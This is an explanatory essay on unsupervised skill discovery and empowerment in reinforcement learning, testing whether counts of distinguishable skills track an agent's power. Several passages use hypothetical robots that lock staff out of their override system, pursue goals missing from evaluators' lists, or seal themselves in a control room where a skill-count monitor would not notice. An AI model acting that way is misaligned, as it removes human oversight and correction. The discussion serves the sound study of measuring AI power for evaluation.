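# Do counts of distinguishable skills measure power over outcomes that matter?

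## How distinguishable skills are counted and what the count is asked to measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and observing the results. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze or the picture on a game screen. It picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. Normally a designer also supplies a reward, a number that goes up when the agent does what the designer wants, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

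In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent has no task and no reward set by a designer. It is trained to develop many behaviours that an observer could tell apart by their results, in the hope that these will help the agent learn later tasks faster. The procedure also produces an effective count of distinguishable behaviours. Because this count can be computed without specifying a goal, some researchers have read it as a neutral measure of how much control an agent has. Whether that reading is justified depends a good deal on how the count is calculated.

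### One round of training

A skill is a policy that the agent selects with a label z and then follows for a stretch of time. Usually one model covers all the skills by taking both the state and the label as input, so the agent's behavior in a given state depends on the label. A second model, the discriminator, receives observed features O, which are some part or summary of the trajectory, and returns a probability q(z | O) for each label.

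Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration*, used a small test world that makes the procedure easy to follow. It is a grid of 104 squares divided into four rooms. The agent starts in the top left corner, can step in four directions or stay put, and has 20 steps. There are 128 labels. One round goes like this:

1. The program draws a label z at random, with the same probability p(z) = 1/128 for each.
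2. The agent follows skill z for 20 steps.
3. The discriminator receives O, here just the square on which the agent ended, and spreads its probability over the 128 labels.
4. The agent receives the reward r = log₂ q(z | O) − log₂ p(z).
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards higher r. Supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) adjusts the discriminator so that it puts more probability on the label the program really drew.

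The reward compares the probability the discriminator assigns to the right label after seeing the trajectory with the probability that label had beforehand. If the discriminator ignores the trajectory and assigns 1/128 to each of the 128 labels, the reward is zero. If it assigns all its probability to the right label, the reward is log₂ 128, or 7 bits. If it assigns less than 1/128 to the right label, the reward is negative.

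The policy and discriminator therefore improve together. Strouse and colleagues describe this as a cooperative communication game in which the trajectory is a message that conveys the skill's label. If skills 3 and 40 both end in the same corner, the discriminator can at best split its probability between them. Both skills then earn less reward, so the agent can earn more by sending one of them elsewhere. None of the five steps takes into account what any square is useful for.

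### From the reward to a skill count

Two ideas from information theory turn this reward into a count. The entropy of a random variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

For N equally likely labels it is log₂ N, and any other distribution over the N labels gives less. The mutual information between labels and observed features is the amount by which seeing O reduces that uncertainty, on average:

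I(Z; O) = H(Z) − H(Z | O)

Here H(Z | O) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the observer has seen O. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(O) − H(O | Z), and this second form shows why someone might connect it with control. High mutual information requires both that the skills together produce varied results, which makes H(O) large, and that each skill produces its own result reliably, which makes H(O | Z) small.

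The average reward E[r], taken over labels and trajectories, is an estimate of I(Z; O). Strouse and colleagues convert it into an effective number of skills:

n = 2^E[r], with r in bits

Raising 2 to the average number of bits undoes the logarithm and gives a count, n. If an agent has 16 labels and the discriminator always identifies them, the agent earns 4 bits on average, so n = 2⁴ = 16. When identification is imperfect, n is smaller than the number of labels and may not be a whole number.

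Suppose there are four equally likely skills, and that after each trajectory the discriminator gives 0.7 to one label and 0.1 to each of the other three. Suppose too that its favourite is right 70% of the time. Then the average reward is

0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.64 bits

and n ≈ 1.56. A hit rate of 70%, against 25% for blind guessing, sounds like a decent grasp of four skills. The formula credits the agent with about one and a half. That isn't a claim that one and a half behaviours exist. It says that the label and the result share as much information as they would if 1.56 equally likely skills were perfectly distinguishable.

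The count n cannot exceed the number of labels N, whatever the agent can do, because mutual information is at most the entropy of the labels, which is at most log₂ N. The environment also limits the count. In the four-room grid, the agent can reach every square but one in 20 steps, so if only the final square counts, the maximum is 103 skills even with 128 labels. Which limit is lower depends on how many labels the designer chooses. An agent with four labels can have a count of at most four, even in a vast world.

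An inaccurate discriminator also makes the count too low. Let p(z | O) be the true probability of each label given the features. The average reward equals the mutual information minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(z | O) and q(z | O), which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. In the four-skill example, suppose an overconfident discriminator gives 0.97 to its top label and 0.01 to each of the others, but the top label is right only 70% of the time. The trajectories still carry 0.64 bits, but the average reward drops to about −0.02 and n to 0.98. An underconfident discriminator also lowers the count. If it always ranks the right label first but never gives it more than 0.7, n is at most 2.8, when the true figure is 4.

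This bias does more harm in states that the discriminator has not seen in training. Its guesses there are poor, so the reward is low and the agent learns to avoid the places where new skills might lie. Strouse and colleagues added a bonus for states on which several discriminators disagree, a method they called DISDAIN, and it raised the count in their experiments. A low count can therefore mean either that an agent's skills overlap or that the discriminator has not yet learned to tell them apart.

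### VIC, DIAYN and empowerment

The formula leaves two things open: how often each label comes up, and what goes into O. The two best-known methods settle them differently.

In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) gave the discriminator the states in which a skill starts and ends, so skills are distinguished by where they lead, regardless of the route. In their example, an agent has three options (their word for skills). The first always leads to state s₁ and the other two always lead to s₂, so intuitively the agent can do only two different things.

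The formula gives a count of 2 only if the options are sampled with suitable probabilities. If all three are equally likely, the first contributes log₂(1 / ⅓) ≈ 1.58 bits, because its end state, s₁, identifies it. The other two contribute log₂(½ / ⅓) ≈ 0.58 bits each, because the discriminator has to split its guess between them. The average is 0.92 bits, so n ≈ 1.89. If the first option is instead drawn half the time, and the other two share the remaining half in any proportion, the two end states are equally likely, the mutual information is exactly 1 bit, and n = 2. VIC can learn such a distribution over labels during training. If the probabilities are fixed and equal, adding a fourth label that leads to s₁ also brings n to 2, so the shortfall matters little when there are many labels.

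DIAYN, introduced in *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), shows the discriminator every state the agent visits, one at a time, and gives the reward at each step. It keeps the label probabilities equal because Eysenbach and colleagues had found that VIC's learned distribution soon favoured a few skills, which then received all the training. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining identifiable. This drives the skills apart, since a skill that strays close to another's states will be mistaken for it. In grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues could work out the best possible solution exactly. It divides the states evenly among the skills, and each skill spends equal time in every state of its share. The division is perfect with either four or eight labels, so the same world can give a count of four or eight.

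Two skills that reach the same square by different paths can count as two under DIAYN, but VIC would count them as one. Before training starts, the choice of O therefore determines what counts as a difference.

(One trap in the vocabulary: Eysenbach and colleagues also plot an "effective number of skills", but theirs is the exponential of the entropy of the labels alone. It shows how many labels a method still samples, and would be high even if all of them produced the same behaviour.)

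Both methods build on an older quantity, empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005 as a universal measure of control. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that learn temporally extended behaviour, gives the standard definition. The empowerment of a state is the most information that a sequence of n actions from that state can share with the state n steps later, across all ways of choosing the sequence at random. Engineers call this quantity a channel capacity, the most information that a sender could get through a noisy line. Here the input is the action sequence and the output is the state n steps later. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.

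The original definition of empowerment has the agent commit to a whole sequence of actions in advance. Gregor and colleagues objected that this badly understates control in a noisy world, because the agent can't correct for disturbances. They let each action depend on the current state, and measured the difference in a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, where random pushes disturbed the agent. Over 25 steps, committed sequences gave the equivalent of 4.7 distinguishable end states, while policies that react gave 45.9. The environment was identical, so an empowerment figure means little unless the version used to calculate it is also reported.

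The relation between empowerment and a skill count is that between a maximum and one attempt at it. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the maximum *potential* empowerment and the mutual information that a given set of skills achieves *effective* empowerment. Their image is a hiker. At the summit the hiker could take any of a dozen trails, and potential empowerment is high there. Effective empowerment is what the hiker's actual habits of descending by different trails amount to. Skill-learning methods maximise the effective quantity. For the same observed features and the same time horizon, then,

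E[r] ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

and a skill count can fall short of what the situation allows because the discriminator is poor, because training found too few skills, or both. DIAYN fits this picture less exactly than VIC, since its action-randomness term is no part of empowerment, though Eysenbach and colleagues do interpret their objective as the empowerment of an agent whose "actions" are whole skills.

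Gregor and colleagues consider the dependence on learning an advantage. They argue that being able to do something in principle is no use to an agent that cannot learn to do it.

### The test a measure of power must pass

Strouse and colleagues concede that the use of a larger number of effective skills is not obvious. The claim that this number measures power is stronger than the claim that the skills are useful. A measure tracks power over outcomes that matter if ranking agents or situations by it gives the same order as ranking them by how much control the agent has over those outcomes. The comparison can be between two agents in the same situation or between one agent in two situations. The labels, observed features and time allowed must be the same on both sides, because changing any of them can change the count without changing the agent's abilities.

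The count is meant to rank starting points by power, which requires more than a correlation or a guaranteed minimum. Ji and colleagues prove a guaranteed minimum for a world with finitely many states. If a reward function is drawn at random in a way that treats all states alike, the return from the best available skill has a lower bound that rises in proportion to the mutual information. They stress that this does not establish a ranking, and they give a counterexample in which one starting point offers two well-separated destinations and another offers three that are harder to reach.

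A starting point with a higher count can offer a lower average reward. Suppose an agent at the first starting point can reach either of two destinations with certainty, which gives 1 bit, or n = 2. At the second, it can aim for any of three destinations, with probability 0.8 of reaching the chosen one and 0.1 of landing in each of the others, which gives 0.66 bits, or n ≈ 1.58. Each destination has an independent random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent chooses its skill after seeing the rewards. Its average reward is 0.56 from the first starting point and 0.59 from the second, although the first has the higher count. The difference is small, and it reverses if the agent's aim is somewhat worse, but no lower bound on the return rules out this mismatch.

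In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare rankings directly. They consider a person whose goal an observer cannot see, and distinguish three quantities. Empowerment is how much influence the person could exert. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting trajectory, which is the skill-count formula with a goal in place of the label z. Attainment is the probability that the person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. The paper's measure of individual power combines the attainments over a family of candidate goals.

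The comparison used 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. In every state the person had eight actions and there were five possible outcomes, each a candidate goal. The person always took the action most likely to produce the goal. The 50 states were ranked by empowerment, by goal revelation, and by an attainment score that rises strictly with individual power. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.58 between empowerment and the attainment score, so the two rankings put roughly four in five pairs of states in the same order. Between goal revelation and the attainment score it averaged 0.62. The same state ranked first on both of these measures in only 41.8% of environments, although the state with the best attainment score was usually near the top for goal revelation.

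These figures are respectable for a rough guide. But as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the setting favours agreement, because the person might want any of the outcomes and so none of the control is irrelevant. Limiting the test to outcomes "that matter" therefore excludes nothing. In most real settings it would exclude some outcomes, and someone has to decide which goals belong in the family and how much weight each one gets. Much of the appeal of a skill count is that its user doesn't have to make that decision.

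People arguing about power tend to conflate three properties of an agent. Its competence is what it has learned to bring about reliably. For example, a hospital robot might be able to lay out instruments in hundreds of distinct arrangements. A skill count bears most directly on this property. The agent's control of important outcomes is how far it could settle things that people or other agents have reason to care about, such as whether an operating theatre has electricity. Its capacity to remove people's control is how far it could reduce what they are able to attain. The robot would have this capacity if it could lock the staff out of the system that lets them overrule it.

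A measure of the robot's own repertoire may miss the lockout, because the lockout changes the staff's prospects. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute a person's individual power for a fixed robot policy, so how well the same person can attain the same goals depends on that policy. On that approach, the robot's capacity to remove people's control would be the drop in their attainment between its most accommodating policy and its most obstructive one. The calculation starts from people's goals and uses no skill labels.

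## The case for counting: a large reliable repertoire is control

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment as a measure of control that does not start from anyone's goals. In *Empowerment* (2005), they objected that designers of adaptive systems have to write a new utility function, a formula that scores how desirable each situation is, for every system and every task. Animals seem to rely on something more general. Bacteria do better with more sugar, chimpanzees with higher standing in their group, and people with more money, and Klyubin and colleagues argued that all of these open up options. Sugar lets a bacterium survive long enough to reach more places, standing gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things.

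They also point to the board game Othello, where strategy advanced once players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. More mobility is better on average. But two moves may lead to the same result, and one move may lead to different results on different occasions. Counting distinguishable results instead of moves deals with both problems.

We still need to define when two results are different. Whether you turn a page with your left hand or your right, you see the same page afterward, but the turning feels different. Klyubin and colleagues count results as different if the agent's own sensors register a difference, and they accept some odd consequences. If a neurosurgeon can see that you make a neuron fire, but you never perceive any effect of it, then you have no control over that neuron in their sense. If an animal living in permanent darkness can produce a flash that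 it sees, the flash counts, whether or not it is useful. They think the measure's greatest strength is that nobody has to assign meaning to what the sensors register.

In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid had a sensor with 16 possible readings, which gave a rough bearing to a signal source. A program evolved a set of up to ten moves for the agent to maximise its empowerment over four steps. Near the source, a set of four moves was enough to produce any of the 16 readings (4 bits), and a small penalty on extra moves led the program to drop the rest. Twenty squares away, the best set it found could produce only seven readings (2.807 bits). The program found a sensible set of moves for each place without any information about which bearing was worth having.

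Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a later introduction also called *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew as an example. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't imagined their whole lives with and without it. The same goes for being rich, healthy and free. Salge and colleagues suggest that the common element is preparedness. They treat the number of options as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. They present both steps as hypotheses that existing work does not yet settle.

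Klyubin and colleagues summarise their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Between two Othello positions that are otherwise alike, the one with more moves is better. If one position has more moves and the other has better-placed pieces, the principle doesn't apply, although a count of moves would still rank the first position higher.

### Why only reliable options count

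Gregor and colleagues extended this idea from sequences of actions to learned skills. They describe the set of options as everything an agent could achieve, whatever it intends. This fits the ordinary idea of power quite well. A locksmith with no wish to enter your house can still open its door, and a measure based only on what the locksmith habitually does would leave out that ability.

The count excludes duplicates, options that the agent can't learn to use, and variety that the agent doesn't control. Without these exclusions, the set would grow without limit. Gregor and colleagues tested whether the count ignores uncontrolled variety, using pictures of two handwritten digits. The agent could raise or lower either digit, or leave both alone, and after each action the environment showed randomly chosen handwritten examples of the resulting digits. There were 60,000² possible pictures but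 only 100 pairs of digits. After training, the agent had the equivalent of 99.5 distinguishable end states over ten actions. A measure of the pictures' variety would have mostly reflected differences in handwriting, which the agent couldn't influence.

Their "dangerous" grid world shows why reliability depends on feedback. A narrow corridor leads into an open square whose cells alternate like those of a chessboard. Only left and right are safe moves on one set of cells, and only up and down are safe on the other. Any other action, including staying put, sends the agent to a corner where it will probably be stuck for a long time. Safe moves also sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was.

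An agent that looks at its cell before each move never falls into the trap, but one that commits to a plan in advance soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. If a safe move succeeds four times in five, each move after the first in a fixed plan has at most a 0.8 chance of suiting the agent's actual cell. The chance of completing six moves without falling is then at most 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For 20 moves, it is at most about 1.4%.

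Gregor and colleagues computed the exact empowerment of every cell for committed sequences of one to six actions. The square scored low, and its score fell as the sequences grew longer. An agent that used this figure to decide where to go would retreat to the corridor. When they trained skills that could react to the current state, the agent learned to navigate to different places all over the square. They argue that the empowerment of the square then grows quadratically with the length of a skill. (Strictly, this should apply to the number of reachable cells. The logarithm of that number grows much more slowly.)

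The result went against expectations in the field. Salge and colleagues had supposed that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, though they knew of an example where it increased empowerment. Gregor and colleagues admit that their grid might look contrived, but reply that the problem is everywhere. For example, they note that people walk across cities quite safely, and almost nobody could do it by following a list of steps fixed in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from a definition of empowerment that allows for feedback.

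The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. The earlier comparison of 4.7 with 45.9 end states in a noisy grid used a version of VIC that treats the whole trajectory as the option. In *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, Kwon (2020) proved that this version's reward is biased in random environments because it omits a term for the environment's transitions, and that training can therefore settle on a worse solution. The dangerous grid doesn't have this problem, since the scores for committed sequences are exact and the reacting skills came from the version with explicit labels. However, Gregor and colleagues report no count for those skills, only a map of where they end.

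The dangerous grid is good evidence for the counting view because the two agents have the same body and the same square, and differ only in whether they can use what they see. The reacting agent can always ignore its sensors, so it can do everything the committed agent can do, and more, and is at least as likely to reach any goal. Here the count and any reasonable measure of power must agree on which agent ranks higher. The grid doesn't help with the disputed cases, in which each agent can do things the other can't.

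### What maximising the information guarantees

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) gave a theoretical argument for large repertoires in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by a distribution ρ(s), the share of its time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, each policy is a point in a triangle. If an agent can achieve two such distributions, it can also achieve any weighted average of them with a single policy. The achievable distributions therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

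A reward r(s) assigns a value to each state, and a policy's return is proportional to Σ ρ(s) r(s). Because this is a weighted sum, at least one of the best policies lies at a corner of the polytope. Every corner is also best for some reward.

When the discriminator sees one visited state at a time, as in DIAYN, the mutual information between state and label is an average distance:

I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) D(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ(s))

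Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ρ(s) is the average distribution over all the skills. To maximise the sum, a method must put all its probability on the policies farthest from the average, which lie at corners. So every skill in an ideally trained repertoire is the best possible policy for some reward, though not necessarily one that anyone would care about. This supports the counting view, because such a repertoire contains no half-competent skills.

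The converse fails, as many optimal policies never become skills. Take a house with a kitchen, a hall and a cellar, and an agent with three extreme policies:

| Policy | Kitchen | Hall | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the kitchen | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Stay near the hall | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Visit the cellar as much as possible | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Mutual information is highest when the first two policies each have probability ½ and the third, the cellar policy, has none. Each of the first two is then 0.67 bits from the average, while the cellar policy is only 0.20 bits away, so giving it any probability would lower the mutual information. But if the reward is in the cellar, the cellar policy is the agent's best. Eysenbach and colleagues give their own example, in which a three-state world yields only two distinct skills.

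They also prove that there are at most |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states, unless the corners are arranged in an exceptional way, with more than |S| of them tied for the greatest distance from the average. The proof relies on every skill in use being equally far from the average distribution. That average has |S| − 1 free coordinates, and the common distance is one more unknown, so |S| skills are enough to determine both. A further skill would generally violate the equal-distance condition.

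There can be as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there can be up to 1,048,576 corners but at most ten distinct skills. Adding more labels doesn't help, because the extra ones duplicate skills already in use. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that an agent that only picks its best existing skill for a new task will do badly on many reward functions.

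Their main theorem therefore concerns the skills' average state distribution instead of the individual skills. It models adaptation to an unknown task in three steps:

1. The agent starts from a state distribution ρ.
2. An adversary picks the reward r.
3. The agent moves to the distribution ρ* that minimises regret + D(ρ* ‖ ρ), where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return.

The divergence is a charge for how far the agent has to move. The theorem is that the best ρ, the one with the smallest worst-case total, is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. With natural logarithms,

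min over ρ, max over r, of (regret + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)) = max over p(z) of I(S; Z)

In the proof, the agent's best response to a given reward is to multiply ρ(s) by e^r(s) and rescale. Whichever achievable distribution the adversary wants to make optimal, the worst total it can impose is that distribution's divergence from ρ. The agent therefore needs the ρ whose farthest achievable distribution is as close as possible, like a fire station placed as near as possible to the most remote house. This ρ is also the average of the distributions that maximise mutual information, a known result in information theory.

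The assumptions are strong. The world has finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and each skill can have its own parameters. The adaptation step is the least realistic part because it moves directly from one state distribution to another, as if the agent already knew how changing its policy would change the states it visits. A real agent would have to explore to find this out. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model of adaptation is idealised.

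### Preparation for unknown tasks is different from power

The theorem supports a narrow version of the claim that learning more skills helps an agent with tasks it doesn't know in advance. It has no direct bearing on the claim that an agent with more skills has more power, though people who cite results like this one can confuse the two.

The first claim holds only at the maximum. In a given environment, the skills with the highest possible mutual information prepare an agent best, in the theorem's sense, but a repertoire with a higher count than another doesn't necessarily prepare an agent better. Suppose an agent can settle at once in any of four rooms. Agent A has a count of 3, because it has three skills and uses each to settle in a different room, never visiting the fourth. Agent B has a count of 1, because its only skill is to wander among all four rooms, spending a quarter of its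 time in each.

Yet B starts from the average distribution that the theorem recommends, and its worst-case total is ln 4, or about 1.39. A's worst-case total is unlimited because its average distribution gives the fourth room a probability of zero. The modelled adaptation puts an infinite penalty on moving there, and the adversary can make the reward there as large as it likes. A therefore ranks higher by the count, while B ranks higher by the theorem. A seems to have more control right now, because it can choose between three results and B can't choose anything.

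The theorem also can't be used to rank agents' power across environments, because it equates the maximum mutual information with the smallest worst-case total, for which lower is better. That total is ln 2, or 0.69, for an agent that can settle in either of two rooms, and ln 8, or 2.08, for an agent that can settle in any of eight. The second agent has more options, but its total is worse because it has more to prepare for.

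Inferring power from skills requires an assumption about which results matter. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) explicitly assumes that higher empowerment means higher expected reward if rewards are uniformly distributed. The earlier example of two and three destinations shows that even this kind of symmetry doesn't always give the right order. Economists have instead derived the counting of options from axioms about freedom of choice.

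### A list of goals can miss the one that matters

Neutrality also appeals to people who worry about what machines might do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, looked for a general rule for robots that work around people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws required robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, and his stories are about the loopholes in those laws. Salge and Polani use empowerment to express similar aims without requiring the robot to understand human language and conventions. They demonstrate the principle in small examples. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with attempts to define correct behaviour from the top down.

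The same reasoning applies to measuring a robot's power. Suppose evaluators list twenty goals and test how well a robot could achieve each one. If its actual goal isn't on the list, the robot may score low and still be very capable of achieving it. A longer list helps only if the evaluators think of the missing goal, which they may not, particularly if it emerged unintentionally during training. A skill count doesn't require them to guess the goal. If the robot has learned many reliable ways to change its surroundings, the count will be high whatever its goal is.

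I think this is a good reason to compute a count alongside any list of goals, but the protection is weaker than it looks.

The observed features O are also a kind of list. If O contains only the robot's final position, changing a password doesn't affect O, so the count misses this unlisted goal just as the evaluators did. The original version of empowerment similarly excludes effects that the agent can't sense, so harm that a robot caused without sensing it would not add to its score.

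Evaluators also can't tell from a high count what caused it. If a robot goes from 50 distinguishable skills to 500, they know it can do more, but they still have to find out whether any of the new skills is dangerous.

Some goals require an agent to give up options. Salge and colleagues warn that an algorithm that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state with low empowerment. If a robot's goal is to seal itself permanently inside a control room, its skill count falls when it succeeds, so an observer watching only for rising counts would see nothing to worry about.

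## The case for keeping the count but changing what counts as a difference

The same agent can have 1,024 distinguishable skills, 11 or one, depending on the observed features O that the discriminator receives. Suppose the agent controls ten lamps, each either on or off, and can set them to any of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. If O includes the state of every lamp, the agent can have 1,024 skills. If O is only the number of lamps lit, which ranges from zero to ten, the agent can have at most 11. If O includes nothing about the lamps, the count is 1.

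Several researchers have kept the aim of learning many distinguishable skills but changed what counts as a difference between two skills. They ask how far apart the skills' results are, as well as whether an observer can tell them apart.

### What happens when the view changes

The agent reaches a count of 11 only if it adapts its skills to the discriminator's new input. Suppose it has learned one skill for each of the 1,024 patterns and uses them equally often, and someone then changes the discriminator's input to a tally of lit lamps. Five lamps are lit in 252 patterns and none in only one, so tallies near the middle occur far more often than extreme ones. The mutual information drops from 10 bits to 2.71, and the count drops to about 6.5. To reach 11, the agent has to produce every tally equally often, for example with 11 skills that each light a different number of lamps.

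The count fell because of a general rule called the data-processing inequality. If O′ depends on the trajectory only through O, as the tally depends on the pattern, then O′ can't carry more information about the skill label than O does:

I(Z; O′) ≤ I(Z; O)

To see why, split the information in O into the part that survives in O′ and the rest:

I(Z; O) = I(Z; O′) + I(Z; O | O′)

The last term is the information O adds for an observer who already knows O′, and it can't be negative. For the lamps, the equation is 10 = 2.71 + 7.29, where the 7.29 bits are the information about *which* lamps are lit, given how many.

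The same equation shows that finer features can raise the count even when the agent doesn't change. If the observer starts with the tally and later installs a camera that shows every lamp, the count for the same skills rises from 6.5 to 1,024. Features that the agent doesn't influence, such as the weather, add nothing to the count.

The rule also holds for the best achievable count. The skills that carry the most information about O′ carry at least as much about O, so a finer view never lowers the maximum.

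A *measured* count can still rise when the view gets coarser, because the inequality applies only to the true mutual information. Suppose the discriminator receives a large photograph of the lamps and has barely learned to read it, so the agent earns an average of 2 bits instead of 10 and the count is 4. If the discriminator receives the tally instead, it soon extracts all 2.71 bits, and the count rises to 6.5.

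### Counts taken at different times

This makes a changing skill count hard to interpret in an open-ended environment, where new kinds of objects and situations keep appearing. Suppose an observer has been tracking ten lamps in a house and adds five more to O. The maximum count goes from 1,024 to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. If the measured count also rises, the agent may have learned to use newly installed lamps, which is a gain in competence. But the agent may have controlled all fifteen lamps from the start, and the observer may have only now begun to look at the last five, in which case neither the agent nor the house has changed.

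Let X stand for the new features. The total information then splits into an old part and a new part:

I(Z; O, X) = I(Z; O) + I(Z; X | O)

The first term uses only the old features, so its value can be compared with last year's if the labels, time limit and amount of training are the same. The second term has no earlier value unless someone kept recordings of the earlier behaviour detailed enough to show X. If those recordings exist, the observer can calculate both years' counts with the new features. Otherwise, the observer can't tell how much of a rise from 1,024 to 32,768 is due to the agent.

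Keeping the old features forever doesn't solve the problem, because the count then misses any new ability that doesn't affect them. The count can even fall, because an agent with a fixed supply of 1,024 labels that uses some for the new lamps has fewer left for the old ones.

### Why static skills are enough

Mutual information also doesn't depend on the size of a difference. If an observer could work out O from a transformed version f(O), the data-processing inequality applies in both directions, so I(Z; f(O)) = I(Z; O). Shrinking all of a robot's movements to a thousandth of their size therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged, as long as the discriminator can still tell them apart.

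Seohong Park is the first author of three papers that try to fix this. The earliest, *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi et al., 2022), describes how the problem arises. Once the discriminator identifies every skill perfectly, making the skills more different doesn't increase the objective. Sixteen skills that hold a robot's leg at slightly different angles score 4 bits, the same as sixteen skills that run in different directions. Static poses are easier to learn and more predictable than running, so training tends to find them first.

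Park and colleagues found this in experiments on simulated bodies, including Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a flat plane. In Ant, without hints from their designers, DIAYN and DADS learned to hold different postures on the spot. DADS also maximises mutual information, but by predicting the next state from the skill. On both bodies, the two methods ended up changing the robot's state less between the start and end of a trajectory than a policy that acts at random. When HalfCheetah had to jump over hurdles, both methods did worse with skills that had been trained for longer.

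Designers already had a workaround called the x-y prior. They gave the discriminator only the robot's position on the floor, and the robot learned to move around. By the data-processing inequality, this can only lower the maximum count, yet in this case it gave the designers more useful skills. The drawbacks are that a person has to pick the features and that the robot has no incentive to learn anything but moving from place to place.

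### LSD: distance travelled

The remedy in the 2022 paper is Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD). It replaces the discriminator with a function φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, typically two. A skill z is a direction in this space rather than a label from a list.

Write Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) for the change from the first state to the last. A mutual-information method with a standard discriminator gives skill z a reward of −½‖z − Δ‖², plus a constant. Expanding the square, and averaging over skills and trajectories, gives

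E[Δ·z] − ½ E[‖Δ‖²] + constant

The first term grows as the agent moves further in the direction of z, and the second is a penalty for moving far. The reward is highest when Δ equals z exactly, so going further lowers it. LSD drops the penalty and adds a condition:

maximise E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

Without the condition, φ could make a twitch look like a journey by multiplying everything by a million. The condition, called a Lipschitz constraint, prevents this, because φ can't place two states further apart than they really are. The agent can then only keep raising its reward by changing the state more. Training repeats three steps:

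1. The program draws a skill z at random.
2. The agent follows it and earns (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·z at each step. These rewards add up to Δ·z.
3. The program adjusts the policy and φ to increase the total, while keeping φ within the constraint.

The agent also uses the function φ to choose a skill for a new destination. It subtracts φ(current state) from φ(goal) and follows the skill that points in that direction.

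Park and colleagues tested this in a toy world where a point moves around a plane. The agent trained on trajectories of 10 steps, then had 100 steps to reach a random goal. When the goals lay within 10 units of the centre on each axis, LSD reached all of them. When they lay within 80 units, LSD reached 92%, DIAYN 5%, and a version of DIAYN with the x-y prior 15%.

The gap partly reflects how the methods choose a skill. DIAYN uses its discriminator to find the skill that matches the goal, but the goals were up to 40 units away, and the discriminator had not been trained on goals that distant. The skills it picked had an average length of 3.84, which random draws during training exceed only about once in 1,600 times. LSD avoids this problem by rescaling its chosen direction to a normal length.

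LSD still leaves the observer a choice, because ‖x − y‖ depends on the units. If position is in metres and joint angles are in degrees, walking one metre changes the state by 1 and bending a knee by 90 degrees changes it by 90. Park and colleagues therefore divide each number in the state by how much it varies under a random policy. This is sensible, but another convention would give different skills. They acknowledge that the skills still depend on the shape of the reachable region in the rescaled state space, and that the distance may not mean much when the state is an image.

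### CSD: changes that are hard to make

A simulated robot arm with an object on a table shows another weakness of LSD. The state includes the positions of both the gripper and the object, in the same units, so LSD can cover a lot of distance by moving only the gripper. When it received the full state, it learned to move the gripper without moving the object.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, keep LSD's reward but change its idea of distance. They first prove that the ordinary distance in the constraint can be swapped for any non-negative function d:

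‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y)

Their method, CSD, uses a d that is large for changes the agent can't yet make easily. A model learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state s, using data from the agent's present skills. Its prediction has a mean μ(s) and a spread Σ(s), and

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

For a single coordinate, this is the squared ratio of the prediction error to the usual spread. Up to scaling and a constant, it equals −log q(s′ | s), where q is the probability density the model assigns to the next state. Rare changes therefore count as large.

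Suppose the gripper's position typically varies by 5 cm from one step to the next. An unexpected 5 cm movement of the gripper has a distance of 1. If the object hardly ever moves, its spread might be 1 mm, and pushing it 5 cm has a distance of 50², or 2,500. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to push the object. Once regular pushing has increased the object's spread to 5 cm, the same push has a distance of 1, and something else becomes the most rewarding thing to change.

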